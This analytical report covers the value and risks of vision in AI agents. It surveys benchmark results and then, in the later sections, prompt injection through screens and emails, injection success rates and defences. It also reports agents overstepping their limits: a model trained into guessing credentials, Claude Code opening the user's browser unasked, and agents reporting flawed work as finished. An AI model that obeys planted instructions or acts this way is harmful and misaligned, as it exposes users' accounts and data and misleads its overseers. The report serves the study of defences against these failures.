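Vision is useful to programmers because it lets an agent check its own work. Suppose an agent builds a web page with white text over a pale sky in a photograph. The code may be valid and every element in the right place, but the text is unreadable. An agent that can view a screenshot can notice this and darken the background. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports this kind of inspection and self-correction in building web pages and automating office work, and Z.ai similarly describes the vision in GLM-5.3-Flash as closing a loop between code and what appears on the screen.

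In these products, vision makes a coding agent better at work customers already pay for, so it has commercial value even though it isn't sold separately. That value is hard to measure from the outside because subscribers to a coding plan pay the same price whether or not the agent uses screenshots.

Price may have mattered more than image input to some buyers. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* puts the average cost of a task in Artificial Analysis's main index at $0.03 for DeepSeek's text-only V4-Flash and $0.05 for GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model of similar ability. A customer who chose DeepSeek in early August saved about 40% but gave up image input. After August 21, that customer could get image input at DeepSeek's price.

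### OpenAI's investment in computer use

Computer use is where a developer most openly treats vision as a product in its own right. Ari Weinstein and James Sun, who lead OpenAI's computer-use products, discussed them in an October 2026 interview with the venture capital firm a16z. Z Potentials published the interview in Chinese as *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026). Weinstein said that OpenAI had invested heavily in the area and was very optimistic about it. He said the products were already faster than an ordinary person at a computer and nearly faster than an expert.

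Most of the business uses they described were dull, such as procurement and reconciling accounts. Many American finance programs have no API for extracting data quickly, so an agent can open the ledgers on the screen, compare the entries and flag the ones a person should check. Sun said large companies also depend on 15- or 20-year-old programs that have no connections for AI agents and that many employees find hard to use. Some of these companies now write instructions to teach the models how to operate these programs.

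Code can't replace this kind of work, and the people selling the product say that customers want it. They have an obvious interest in saying so, and the interview includes no revenue or user figures. Still, old accounting software is a specific enough market to make their claim credible, and it is unlikely to disappear soon.

OpenAI also sells computer use to consumers through agents called dots, each with its own cloud computer. Sun has one that watches the messaging service Slack for customer complaints. When a complaint comes with an error log, the agent logs in to the site that stores the log, downloads it and analyses it. Using the screen is only one step, and most of the rest is reading and judgement. This fits the interview's description of computer use as a general connection that a model is more likely to need at some point as tasks get more complex.

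Weinstein said that the model before GPT-6 Astra was already very good, but that Astra needed fewer tokens for the same task and did better at creative work such as drawing in Microsoft Paint. He also said it was slightly more reliable, comparing the improvement to the difference between 97% and 99%, which would reduce failures from three in a hundred tasks to one. Artificial Analysis found in December that leading models all complete nearly every short office task, so it makes sense for a developer to compete on speed, price and the last few failures.

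How long this market lasts also depends on websites. OpenAI supports WebMCP, a standard that lets a site offer its functions directly to an agent while a person continues to use the page. Agents have less need to interpret screenshots on sites that adopt it. Publishers that depend on advertising have an incentive not to adopt it, because an agent's visits usually earn them nothing, and some may prefer to block agents altogether.

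### Freelance projects

Customers ultimately pay for finished work, which the Remote Labor Index is meant to measure. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and their score is the share of projects where the result is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. According to Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, that model scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

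Much of the work is visual, including architecture, product design and animation, but a project can have a visual result without requiring the agent to see much. An agent can draw a floor plan by writing commands for a design program that give each wall as a pair of coordinates. It needs vision to use a client's reference photographs or to notice that the finished drawing looks wrong. Running the same agents with image input switched off would show how many of the projects depend on vision.

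Tests of image understanding don't show a comparable gap between these models. On MKA, the test built on drawings and scans, Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by only four points, although it completed about twice as many freelance projects. This may be because Fable is better at planning and finishing long jobs, for reasons unrelated to vision.

Small differences also add up. Suppose a project has 20 parts, all of which must be acceptable, and an agent has probability p of getting each one right. If the parts are independent, its chance of completing the project is p²⁰. An agent with p = 0.957 would complete about 41% of such projects, and one with p = 0.925 about 21%. A difference of about three points on each part nearly doubles the success rate, and better vision could account for some of that difference. The index is therefore good evidence that agents have become far more useful for paid work,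 but it doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from vision.

### A contested frontier or an entry requirement

Whether vision still distinguishes rivals depends on whether one means accepting images or using them well.

Image input has become a basic requirement for competitive models. In June, Willison found it odd that a leading model lacked it, and by the end of November the newest models from both Z.ai and DeepSeek had it. DeepSeek added it without raising the price, and outsiders added it to models they hadn't built. This gives little reason to think developers can charge much extra for it, although DeepSeek generally competes on price and may have absorbed the cost. The requirement is also recent, and GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models without meeting it.

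Developers still compete on how well their models use images. Leading models miss more than a third of the available points on the harder image tests, and DeepSeek admits it trails the closed developers. The same screen can take 384 tokens or 8,160, and that substantially affects what customers get. The companies led by Li and LeCun are making a larger bet, on world models rather than chatbots that accept images.

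Most developers of language models seem to compete mainly on agents that write code and complete office work, with vision as one of several things those agents need. That would explain why Z.ai put its first flagship with vision into a coding subscription, and why DeepSeek wrote more about the cost of memory than about images. OpenAI's computer-use business is the clearest exception, because an agent needs to see the screen to operate a customer's 20-year-old accounting program that has no API.

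## What vision adds to dangerous and protective capabilities

An agent that can operate an old accounting program through its screen can be used for theft as well as for bookkeeping. To measure how much vision adds to that danger, researchers would have to give the same model the same harmful task with and without images. Safety tests seldom make this comparison, but some tests of harmless scientific skills do, and they show that the contribution of vision can vary widely.

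### The same model with and without the picture

*OmniVCBench* (2026) tests models on six-option multiple-choice questions about figures from cell-biology papers. On a sample of 300 questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.3% with the figures and 34.7% without them. Guessing would score 16.7%, so about 56% of the model's above-chance score depended on the figures ((57.3 − 34.7) / (57.3 − 16.7)). The rest came from background knowledge, hints in the options and perhaps memory of the papers. Two much smaller models scored only 13.7% without the figures, so answering from the text alone seems to require a knowledgeable model.

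On the five-option diagnosis questions in *Medical thinking with multiple images* (2026), models given no images scored close to the 20% expected from guessing. Their accuracy rose steadily as they received more of each patient's images, but even with all of them they stayed well below human experts.

Vision can therefore supply about half of a model's skill at a task or nearly all of it, depending on how much the text reveals. Harmful tasks probably vary just as much. A model can't work out where someone took a photograph without the photograph (or a very good description), but it can look for flaws in a program by reading the source code.

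### Virology questions with and without images

Biology falls in between, because laboratory work produces many images but people also write about it at length. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a model helps troubleshoot virology experiments. Epoch AI lists it among the three benchmarks that developers most often use to assess biological risk.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, collected more than 500 questions from 68 experts. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 that remained, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the images are original photographs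 and micrographs, so they are less likely to be in models' training data.

In the multiple-response format, a question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for choosing every correct one and no others. Four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely succeeds. Virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave them questions from their own areas of expertise.

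A newer version of the test has 279 questions, of which 172 need images. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the other 107 for 13 open-weight models, including Beam.

| Who took the test | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | With and without images | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | With and without images | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | With and without images | 52.0% |
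| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Multimodal | 58% |
| Virologists | Text only (newer version) | 21.1% |
| Kimi K3 | Text only (newer version) | 50.5% |
| Beam | Text only (newer version) | 52% |
| GLM-5.2 | Text only (newer version) | 56.4% |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test when SecureBio tested it in April 2026. The Claude figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Small differences between models mean little on this test, because the ranking can change with the version used. Mythos 5 led Opus 5 by 59% to 55% on Anthropic's updated version, but Opus 5 led by 59% to 56% on the older one.

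GLM-5.2 can't accept images, but it led the open-weight models on the text questions, scoring about six points higher than Kimi K3, which accepts images. So a model doesn't need vision to be far better than virologists at those questions.

GLM-5.2 also barely needs vision to match their overall average. If it took the whole of the newer version and got every image question wrong, it would still answer about 60 of the 279 questions correctly, or 21.6%. Two correct answers on the image questions would raise its score above 22.1%, the score at which Anthropic considers a model's performance notable.

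Text-only questions make up less than two fifths of either version, so Mythos 5.1 must have answered many image questions correctly to score 58%. But a strong model might answer some of those without using the images, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the cell-biology figures. Running Mythos 5.1 on the image questions with the images removed would show how much it gains from them.

OpenAI has also used a separate set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio, so these scores are not comparable with those above. People average 40% on this set. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat that average, including the gpt-oss models, which accept only text. This suggests that many of the questions, though described as multimodal, don't depend on the picture.

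SecureBio's biologists found some direct evidence of useful visual skill when they showed the GPT-5.5 checkpoint two figures from an unpublished study. It interpreted both correctly, and it can't have memorised a published discussion of them. But *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of life-science images, includes a question about which panels show blood vessels. The correct answer is panels B and I, but five of the nine answers named only I. An assistant that stops after finding one example could easily mislead someone troubleshooting an experiment.

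None of these scores shows that a model would enable a novice to do dangerous work. VCT covers standard methods that researchers use every day, and it tests advice rather than lab work. SecureBio suggests that the models do well partly because each answer records a consensus among experts, which a system trained on the whole field's writing may reproduce better than any one specialist.

### Finding the place in a photograph

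Geolocation, or working out where someone took a photograph, depends much more heavily on vision. The clues include road markings, the style of signs and the kinds of plants, which trained annotators checked when building the benchmark in *Where on Earth?* (2025). Someone describing a holiday photograph in words would probably leave these details out. A text-only model could still locate a photograph if the file contained GPS coordinates, which it could read with a line of code. *Where on Earth?* removes this metadata so that the benchmark measures only what a model can infer from the picture.

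Researchers score a guess by its distance from the true location. *VeilLens* (2026) uses five cut-offs:

| Distance from the true location | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 0.5 km | Block |
| 1 km | Street |
| 5 km | Neighbourhood |
| 10 km | City |
| 100 km | Region |

A circle with a radius of 1 km covers about 3.1 square kilometres. In a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, it contains about 16,000 people, compared with 1.6 million for a radius of 10 km. Even a very good location guess doesn't identify a home by itself, but it becomes more dangerous when a stalker already knows a name or when the photograph also shows a front door.

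*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet located 60% of the photographs in one collection, GPTGeoChat, to within 1 km, but only 19% in another, Im2GPS. The newer Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on both, with 48% and 14.8%. The choice of photographs matters more than the difference between these two models. Both models are well behind those of late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to what a stalker could do today. The figures also don't compare the models with people who are good at the task.

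The ranking of models can also mislead. *Where or Who?* (2026) reports that "photographer leakage" can reverse it. If several test photographs come from one person, for example, a model might do well by recognising that person's camera or style, which would not help with a stranger's picture.

Even if models locate photographs no better than skilled people do, they let more people do it, and more often. An investigator can spend an evening comparing one photograph with street maps, while a program can send a model every picture someone has posted. The 2025 study of Claude models warns of stalking, targeted harassment and large-scale surveillance. *Where on Earth?* recommends that developers teach models when to decline requests for a precise location, and that systems that look things up keep records for auditors. A model trained to refuse such requests could say that a photograph was taken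 in Portugal but not on which street. This training would restrain open-weight models less, because their users can retrain them.

Vision can also help people hide where they are, since a model that finds the revealing details in a photograph can be used to choose which ones to change. *GeoCloak* (2026) does this by altering clues at the edges of a scene while preserving its meaning. *VeilLens* tests its protection on 500 street photographs from 18 European cities and another 200 from a different source. It counts any guess within 10 km as a failure of privacy. This standard is sensible for hiding which part of a country someone lives in, but a guess 11 km away would count as successful protection even though it might still be in the right city.

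### Identifying people and watching video

A model can identify someone in a photograph by matching the face to one it has seen before, or by reading contextual clues such as a name badge, a team shirt or a house number. Developers can fairly easily train a model to refuse to match faces. Restricting its use of contextual clues is harder, because reading a badge takes the same skill as reading any other printed text.

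To test refusals, developers give a model requests it should decline and grade the responses. In its 2023 work on GPT-4's image input, OpenAI included a category called ungrounded inference, which covers conclusions about a person that the picture doesn't support. OpenAI counted a refusal as correct only if it was concise. The share graded correct rose from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inference and from 44.4% to 72.2% for requests for illicit advice. Because the grading depended on style, a model could improve its score by phrasing its refusals more concisely, without refusing more often.

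The current version of this test pairs an image with a disallowed request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra generally gave safe responses more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it did slightly worse on hate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results for such broad categories are little help in predicting whether Astra would name a stranger in a photograph. Anthropic's September card has sections on child safety, mental health and bias, but none on identifying people from pictures. A good test would also include harmless requests, such as describing what someone is wearing, because a model that refuses to discuss people at all would be useless to many users.

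Models that can process video can search it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, models answered 94.7% of simple questions about clips correctly. Suppose, generously, that a model were that accurate at deciding whether a particular person appears in a clip. Out of 10,000 clips, of which 10 show the person, it would find nine or ten and wrongly flag about 530 others. Nearly all the flagged clips would show somebody else, but a police force or a stalker could still find the system very useful because it would cut the number of clips a human had to check by about 95%.

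### Accounts that open only through a screen

Computer use lets a model operate programs that have no API. A text-only agent can operate some of these too, but it can do very little with a remote desktop, which sends only video of a program running on another machine. If an agent has a password and can interpret the video and click accurately, it can use that program as an employee would.

For fraud, this mostly lowers the cost of labour. Someone with 1,000 stolen passwords might need ten minutes to search each account by hand, or about 167 hours. If the work were as easy as the short office tasks that Artificial Analysis tested in December, GPT-6.1 Terra could do it for about $170, and many copies could work at once. Banks would still notice some of the unusual logins, and developers train their models to refuse such work, but a confusing website with no API would no longer slow a criminal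 down much.

Screen access also makes it harder to limit an honest agent. When a company gives a program access through an API, it can usually choose what the program may do, such as reading invoices but not paying them. An agent working in an employee's open browser can do anything the employee can do there, and the company's records may show its actions as the employee's own. OpenAI addresses this with a confirmation policy, which tells the agent to get the user's approval before, for example, making a purchase or sending certain messages. Unlike a limit built into an API, this works only if the agent recognises which button completes the purchase and obeys the policy.

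### Dangers that need no pictures

Cybersecurity, the capability that OpenAI rates most severely, depends mainly on text. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for it. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This work relies on source code, commands and error messages, which a text-only model can read.

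Persuasion also works largely through words. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards could run an influence campaign by itself. It scored within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test seems too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people. Pictures could make a real campaign more convincing, but the Claude models output only text, so an image generator would have to produce them.

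Even in biology, some of the more worrying results come from questions that models can answer without image input. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 text-only questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because of their potential use as weapons. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts.

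Results from the newest models also don't suggest that better vision is bringing a sudden jump in biological risk. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models. Its most important finding was that an early variant, with the separate filtering system switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had always refused.

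### Vision in the safety frameworks

The leading developers publish frameworks that list which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Neither vision nor computer use has its own category. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the model was rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two categories.

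Anthropic's main thresholds are similar. One pair concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Another pair concerns AI systems that act against people's interests and AI systems that automate research. Vision is part of the evidence for CB-1, through VCT. Anthropic's September card puts chart reading and OSWorld 2.0 in a general chapter on capabilities, and covers malicious computer use in a chapter on the safety of agents. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced the company's next model, lists vision among the improvements but describes special safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology.

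The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework took the same approach. Its thresholds covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

It makes sense to define thresholds by harm rather than skill, because a text-only model that finds software flaws may be a serious danger, while a model that reads charts perfectly is not. But this approach misses smaller-scale harms that vision makes possible. A model that can locate most holiday photographs to within a street could help thousands of stalkers without approaching any threshold for mass casualties. Developers have to address such harms through their ordinary usage rules, which don't require a specific test before release.

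It is also hard to tell how much a visual test counts in the final decision. Recent models all score more than twice VCT's expert average, so that baseline no longer separates them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision that its latest model had not reached CB-2, but complained that the company hadn't made clear what result would have changed its mind. If developers don't say what result would matter, outsiders can't work out whether better image scores would bring a model closer to a threshold.

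### Help for blind users, moderation and checking work

The best-known protective use is describing the world to people who can't see it. OpenAI's first partner for GPT-4's image input was Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people. By September 2023, about 16,000 of its users were testing the feature, and they requested around 25,000 descriptions a day. These figures are good evidence of demand, but they don't measure how many descriptions were right. Accuracy matters more here than in most uses, because someone who can't see a medicine label has no easy way to catch a misreading. Some of these users also want to know who is in a picture, and a strict rule against identifying people denies them that information.

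Moderation needs vision when a caption and a picture are each harmless but together amount to a threat or an insult, because a text filter would pass the caption. OpenAI's tests of image input measure a similar ability, since a model has to understand both the text and the image to recognise that it should decline. But they cover only requests made to the model. Someone running a website would also need to know how often the model misses harmful uploads from users and how often it removes harmless ones.

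A model can also use vision to check finished work. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can test software by itself and help diagnose problems that appear on screen. Like similar accounts from DeepSeek and Z.ai, this is a developer's description rather than a measurement.

Some models in the December study of office tasks made the same mistakes in every attempt, which suggests that a second look has limits. Researchers could measure the benefit by giving the same agent the same jobs with and without a final screenshot, then counting the errors the agent fixes and the correct work it spoils.

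## Attacks through images and screens, and harmful actions by computer-use systems

A computer-use agent takes in whatever is on the screen, including words written by people other than its user, some of whom may want to control it. Prompt injection means planting text or images in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

### Instructions and content in one sequence

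Ordinary software keeps instructions apart from data, so a mail program can display a message containing the words "delete everything" without deleting anything. A language model has no such barrier, because the user's request and the material the model works on enter the same sequence of vectors. Developers mark which part came from the user and train the model to obey that part. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions that someone else put in the material, but it still can.

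Screens mix the sources further. One screenshot of an email account might contain the user's own draft, a stranger's message, an advertisement and the mail program's buttons. These all arrive as image tokens with no label showing who wrote what, so the agent has to judge that from the layout. It also can't ignore all the text on the screen, because it has to follow some of it, such as instructions on a form to put the day before the month.

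In an example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to summarize an inbox, and one email contains hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. If the attack succeeds, the agent forwards the messages as well as writing the summary. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. OpenAI says that attackers who once had to trick a person or find a flaw in the browser can now target the agent working inside it.

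Attackers can use images to get around some filters. A program that scans a page's text for suspicious instructions will miss words inside a photograph or a scanned letter, but a model that accepts images can read them. Google's developer guide *Computer use* describes an optional scan of each screenshot for hidden instructions. An attack may not need words, since researchers showed more than a decade ago that pixel changes too slight for people to notice can make a neural network misidentify an image. Anthropic defines an attack in its tests as a hidden instruction, so the tests don't measure this danger.

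### The same words as text and as an image

Researchers could measure what vision adds to the risk by planting the same sentence in the same task twice, once as text and once in an image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues ran a similar test with misleading hints on geometry problems, and the hints were generally about as effective in the image as in the text. This suggests that a model is no safer when a planted instruction arrives in an image. But the models they tested were small, and the hints led only to wrong answers, not to stolen data.

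Developers' tests of finished agents are more realistic but don't compare attacks through images with attacks through text. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, the agent encounters some attacks in screenshots and others when it reads a page's text, and the published results combine the two.

### Injection rates in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card has the most detailed figures. It reports how often attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in several settings, with and without added defences. In the computer-use and coding tests, the added defences are probes that inspect incoming material and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser test, the added defence is "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that can block dangerous actions.

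| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | With added defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 | 0%, none broken |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 2 | 0.07%, 2 broken |
| Coding, older attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 31 | 2.05%, 18 broken |
| Coding, newer attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 38 | 12.80%, 36 broken |

These are stress tests, and in the coding and computer-use rows the automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios it was tested on, an advantage real attackers usually lack. The browser attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they may understate what an attacker could do by targeting Fable 5.1 directly. Zero breaks in 110 scenarios is also compatible with a true rate as high as 2.7% of similar scenarios, since at that rate the chance of seeing no breaks would be about 5%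 (0.973¹¹⁰).

When a classifier suspects a cybersecurity request, Fable 5.1 passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the two coding tests came through Opus 4.8, so the coding figures don't mean that Fable 5.1 itself is easy to hijack. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) says this was true of every successful attack in Anthropic's tests. That is too broad, because Opus 4.8 accounted for only one of the two successes in computer use, and fallback models accounted for 21 of the 29 in the browser.

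Another test in the same card covers several settings with one benchmark, which the security company Gray Swan built from attacks that people had devised in public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 when it was using a graphical interface, 0.3% when coding and 0.0% when using other tools. This is weak evidence that screens are more dangerous, because only five attacks succeeded in 7,124 runs and the tasks differed between settings. In the adaptive tests above, coding was far more vulnerable than computer use.

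### The change since 2025

Resistance to prompt injection has improved a great deal, though no single test covers the whole period. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports late-2025 results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark. Strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The rate reached 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. In September 2026, Fable 5.1's rates were 0.1% with one attempt and 0.7% with ten.

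Those benchmarks used different attacks, which can change a score considerably. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported its rate on the Gray Swan test as 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card lists 4.8% for the same model, on a test with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and includes the effect of fallback models.

In February 2026, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when it was using a graphical interface, according to VentureBeat. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the September computer-use test also had 14 scenarios and 200 attempts. If the scenarios were the same, the number broken without safeguards fell from 11 to 2 in seven months, though a change in the attacker could account for some of the drop.

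In 2025, Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in the browser against an attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In the September test, no attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with auto mode on, but that test used a different attacker and only ten attempts.

OpenAI's published results are harder to relate to screens because they aren't specifically about computer use. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks in direct instructions and 97.13% of those in outside content, so attacks through outside content succeeded almost 300 times as often (2.87% versus 0.01%). TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in OpenAI's previous generation of models. Without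 the number of attempts, the 2.87% can't be compared with Anthropic's rates.

Google has trained its computer-use models to resist injection, but it published no research or results from red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) when it added screen control to Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen*. Anthropic's card reports an attack success rate of 9.2% for the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. This was the lowest rate for any model from a developer other than Anthropic, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on office workflows, is the only benchmark it knows of with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That suggests Google's newest models are much harder to attack, though PromptArmor is promoting its own test.

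### What a 1% success rate means

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success each time a system reads a page or message that contains one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of resisting 100 attacks in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Most pages and messages don't contain an attack.

Real exposures aren't independent, because whether an attack works depends heavily on the page, task and wording. In Fable 5.1's browser results, for example, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, ten per scenario would break 1 − 0.9736¹⁰ = 23.5% of the scenarios, or about 26 of the 110. The attackers broke only ten, with an average of about three successes in each. A scenario that had resisted a few attempts was likely to resist the rest.

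This clustering makes a person less likely to suffer at least one successful attack than the simple formula suggests, but it makes the worst case worse for the population as a whole. Suppose 1,000 people's agents open the same malicious email. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of obeying it, about ten people lose data. If one such email in a hundred works on every agent and the others work on none, the average is still ten victims per email, but the one that works has 1,000 victims. The second case is a real concern because many people use the same few models. Attackers can also change their approach after a failure, which makes later exposures more dangerous than earlier ones.

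### Harmful requests and the agent's own mistakes

Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* names three risks for agents that control computers: injection, deliberate misuse by the user, and unexpected behaviour by the model. A model that ignores every planted instruction could still delete the wrong folder or help a user stalk someone.

Anthropic tests misuse with 112 harmful tasks that the agent can attempt through a graphical interface or typed commands. They cover three areas:

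- surveillance and unauthorised data collection
- making and distributing harmful content
- abuse on a large scale

Without extra safeguards, Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, refused 96 of the 112 harmful computer-use tasks (85.7%). Opus 5 refused 93.8% and Sonnet 5 refused 84.7%. On a separate set of malicious coding requests, the order of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 reversed, with Mythos 5.1 refusing 90.3% and Opus 5 refusing 83.6%. There is no sign that computer use consistently weakens refusals, but the two sets contained different requests, so comparing them doesn't test this.

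Newer models are not always stricter. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But in coding and computer-use tests without the usual safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison and helped most often with legitimate security work. Resisting injected instructions and refusing a user's malicious requests are evidently different skills, and training a model to follow its user faithfully could improve the first while weakening the second. OpenAI, by contrast, says GPT-6 Astra handles agentic requests to help with fraud or violent attacks more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

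OpenAI also tests for harmful actions that nobody asked for. Tenten reports that the rate of unintended behaviour in OpenAI's internal computer-use test fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra. How serious these failures are depends on what the test counts as unintended, since opening the wrong file does much less harm than sending it to a customer.

Training can also cause such behaviour. Anthropic found that some of the simulated computers it used to train Fable 5.1 had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials. The model then did the same on simulated computers it had not trained on. Anthropic removed the faulty simulated computers from later training runs. Guessing a password to finish an expense claim is still breaking into an account, even though the agent may be trying to help its user.

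### Two incidents from 2026

Search Engine Journal describes a cybersecurity expert in California who found illicit charges on his credit card. He had apparently installed a Claude add-on, called a skill, with instructions for the agent to buy gift accounts using the digital wallet on his computer. A skill is largely a file of written instructions, so the attack probably didn't depend on vision. It was costly because the agent had access to a way to pay. The account is second-hand and doesn't establish how the add-on came to contain those instructions.

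The other case did no harm. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes giving the coding agent Claude Code a screenshot of an unwanted scrollbar and asking it to look for the cause in the software his program depended on. He left the room and came back to find the agent opening windows in his ordinary Firefox browser, and later in Safari. He hadn't told it to use a browser and had thought it couldn't control one. It was using typed commands and a short script to find and inspect the windows.

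Nothing had attacked the agent, and it was working on the task Willison had set, but his everyday browser might have been logged in to his email or bank. The case shows that withholding a computer-use tool doesn't stop an agent from using the screen if it can run commands on the same machine.

### Defences and what they cost

Training is the defence that users notice least. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model the company trained to attack its other models, so that it could find their weaknesses and train against them. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models already topped the usual robustness tests, and it says the models trained this way remain highly capable. Cheaper models are also getting better at resisting attacks, as *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports of Claude Haiku 5.5.

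Letting a model reason before it acts can also help. In Anthropic's computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.57% of attempts without reasoning and 0.18% with it. Reasoning takes more time and tokens at every step, but that seems worthwhile for an agent with access to a bank account.

The probes' effectiveness varies by model and setting. For Fable 5, they stopped about 61% of the otherwise successful attacks in the newer coding test but only 23% of those in computer use. For Sonnet 5 without reasoning, they stopped 79% in computer use and 7% in coding, so the results don't show that probes are consistently worse at spotting instructions in screenshots. The computer-use test had only 14 scenarios, so a few cases can change its percentages a lot.

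Anthropic's tables don't show how often the probes interrupt legitimate work, but its cybersecurity classifiers suggest that filtering can reduce performance. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two models have identical weights, and paddo attributes the gap to safeguards triggered by tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The classifiers also sent requests to a model that was easier to hijack, so a defence against misuse made injection more likely to succeed.

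A second model can check each action before the agent carries it out. OpenAI uses one called Guardian to judge whether an action is safe and fits the user's request, according to one of its product leads in the interview published by Z Potentials. In OpenAI's test of unintended behaviour, a feature called Auto-Review cut the rate by four fifths for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22.0% to 4.3%, but by only a quarter for the newer Astra, from 2.4% to 1.8%. The failures that remain in a better model may be ones that also look reasonable to a checker.

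With user confirmation, a person checks the agent's actions. This is most useful before a payment or a deletion, and it becomes impractical if the agent asks too often. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow on OSWorld 2.0. Approving them all at five seconds each would take 26 minutes, and by the end most people would be approving without reading. OpenAI's product lead made the related point that an agent slow enough for a person to watch saves little time. Companies can therefore choose which kinds of action need approval.

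Confirmation also works only if the user knows what the agent is doing. In the competition behind Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model failed at least once. Agents already tend to report office work as finished when it contains errors, so a normal-looking final message is not evidence that the task went as intended.

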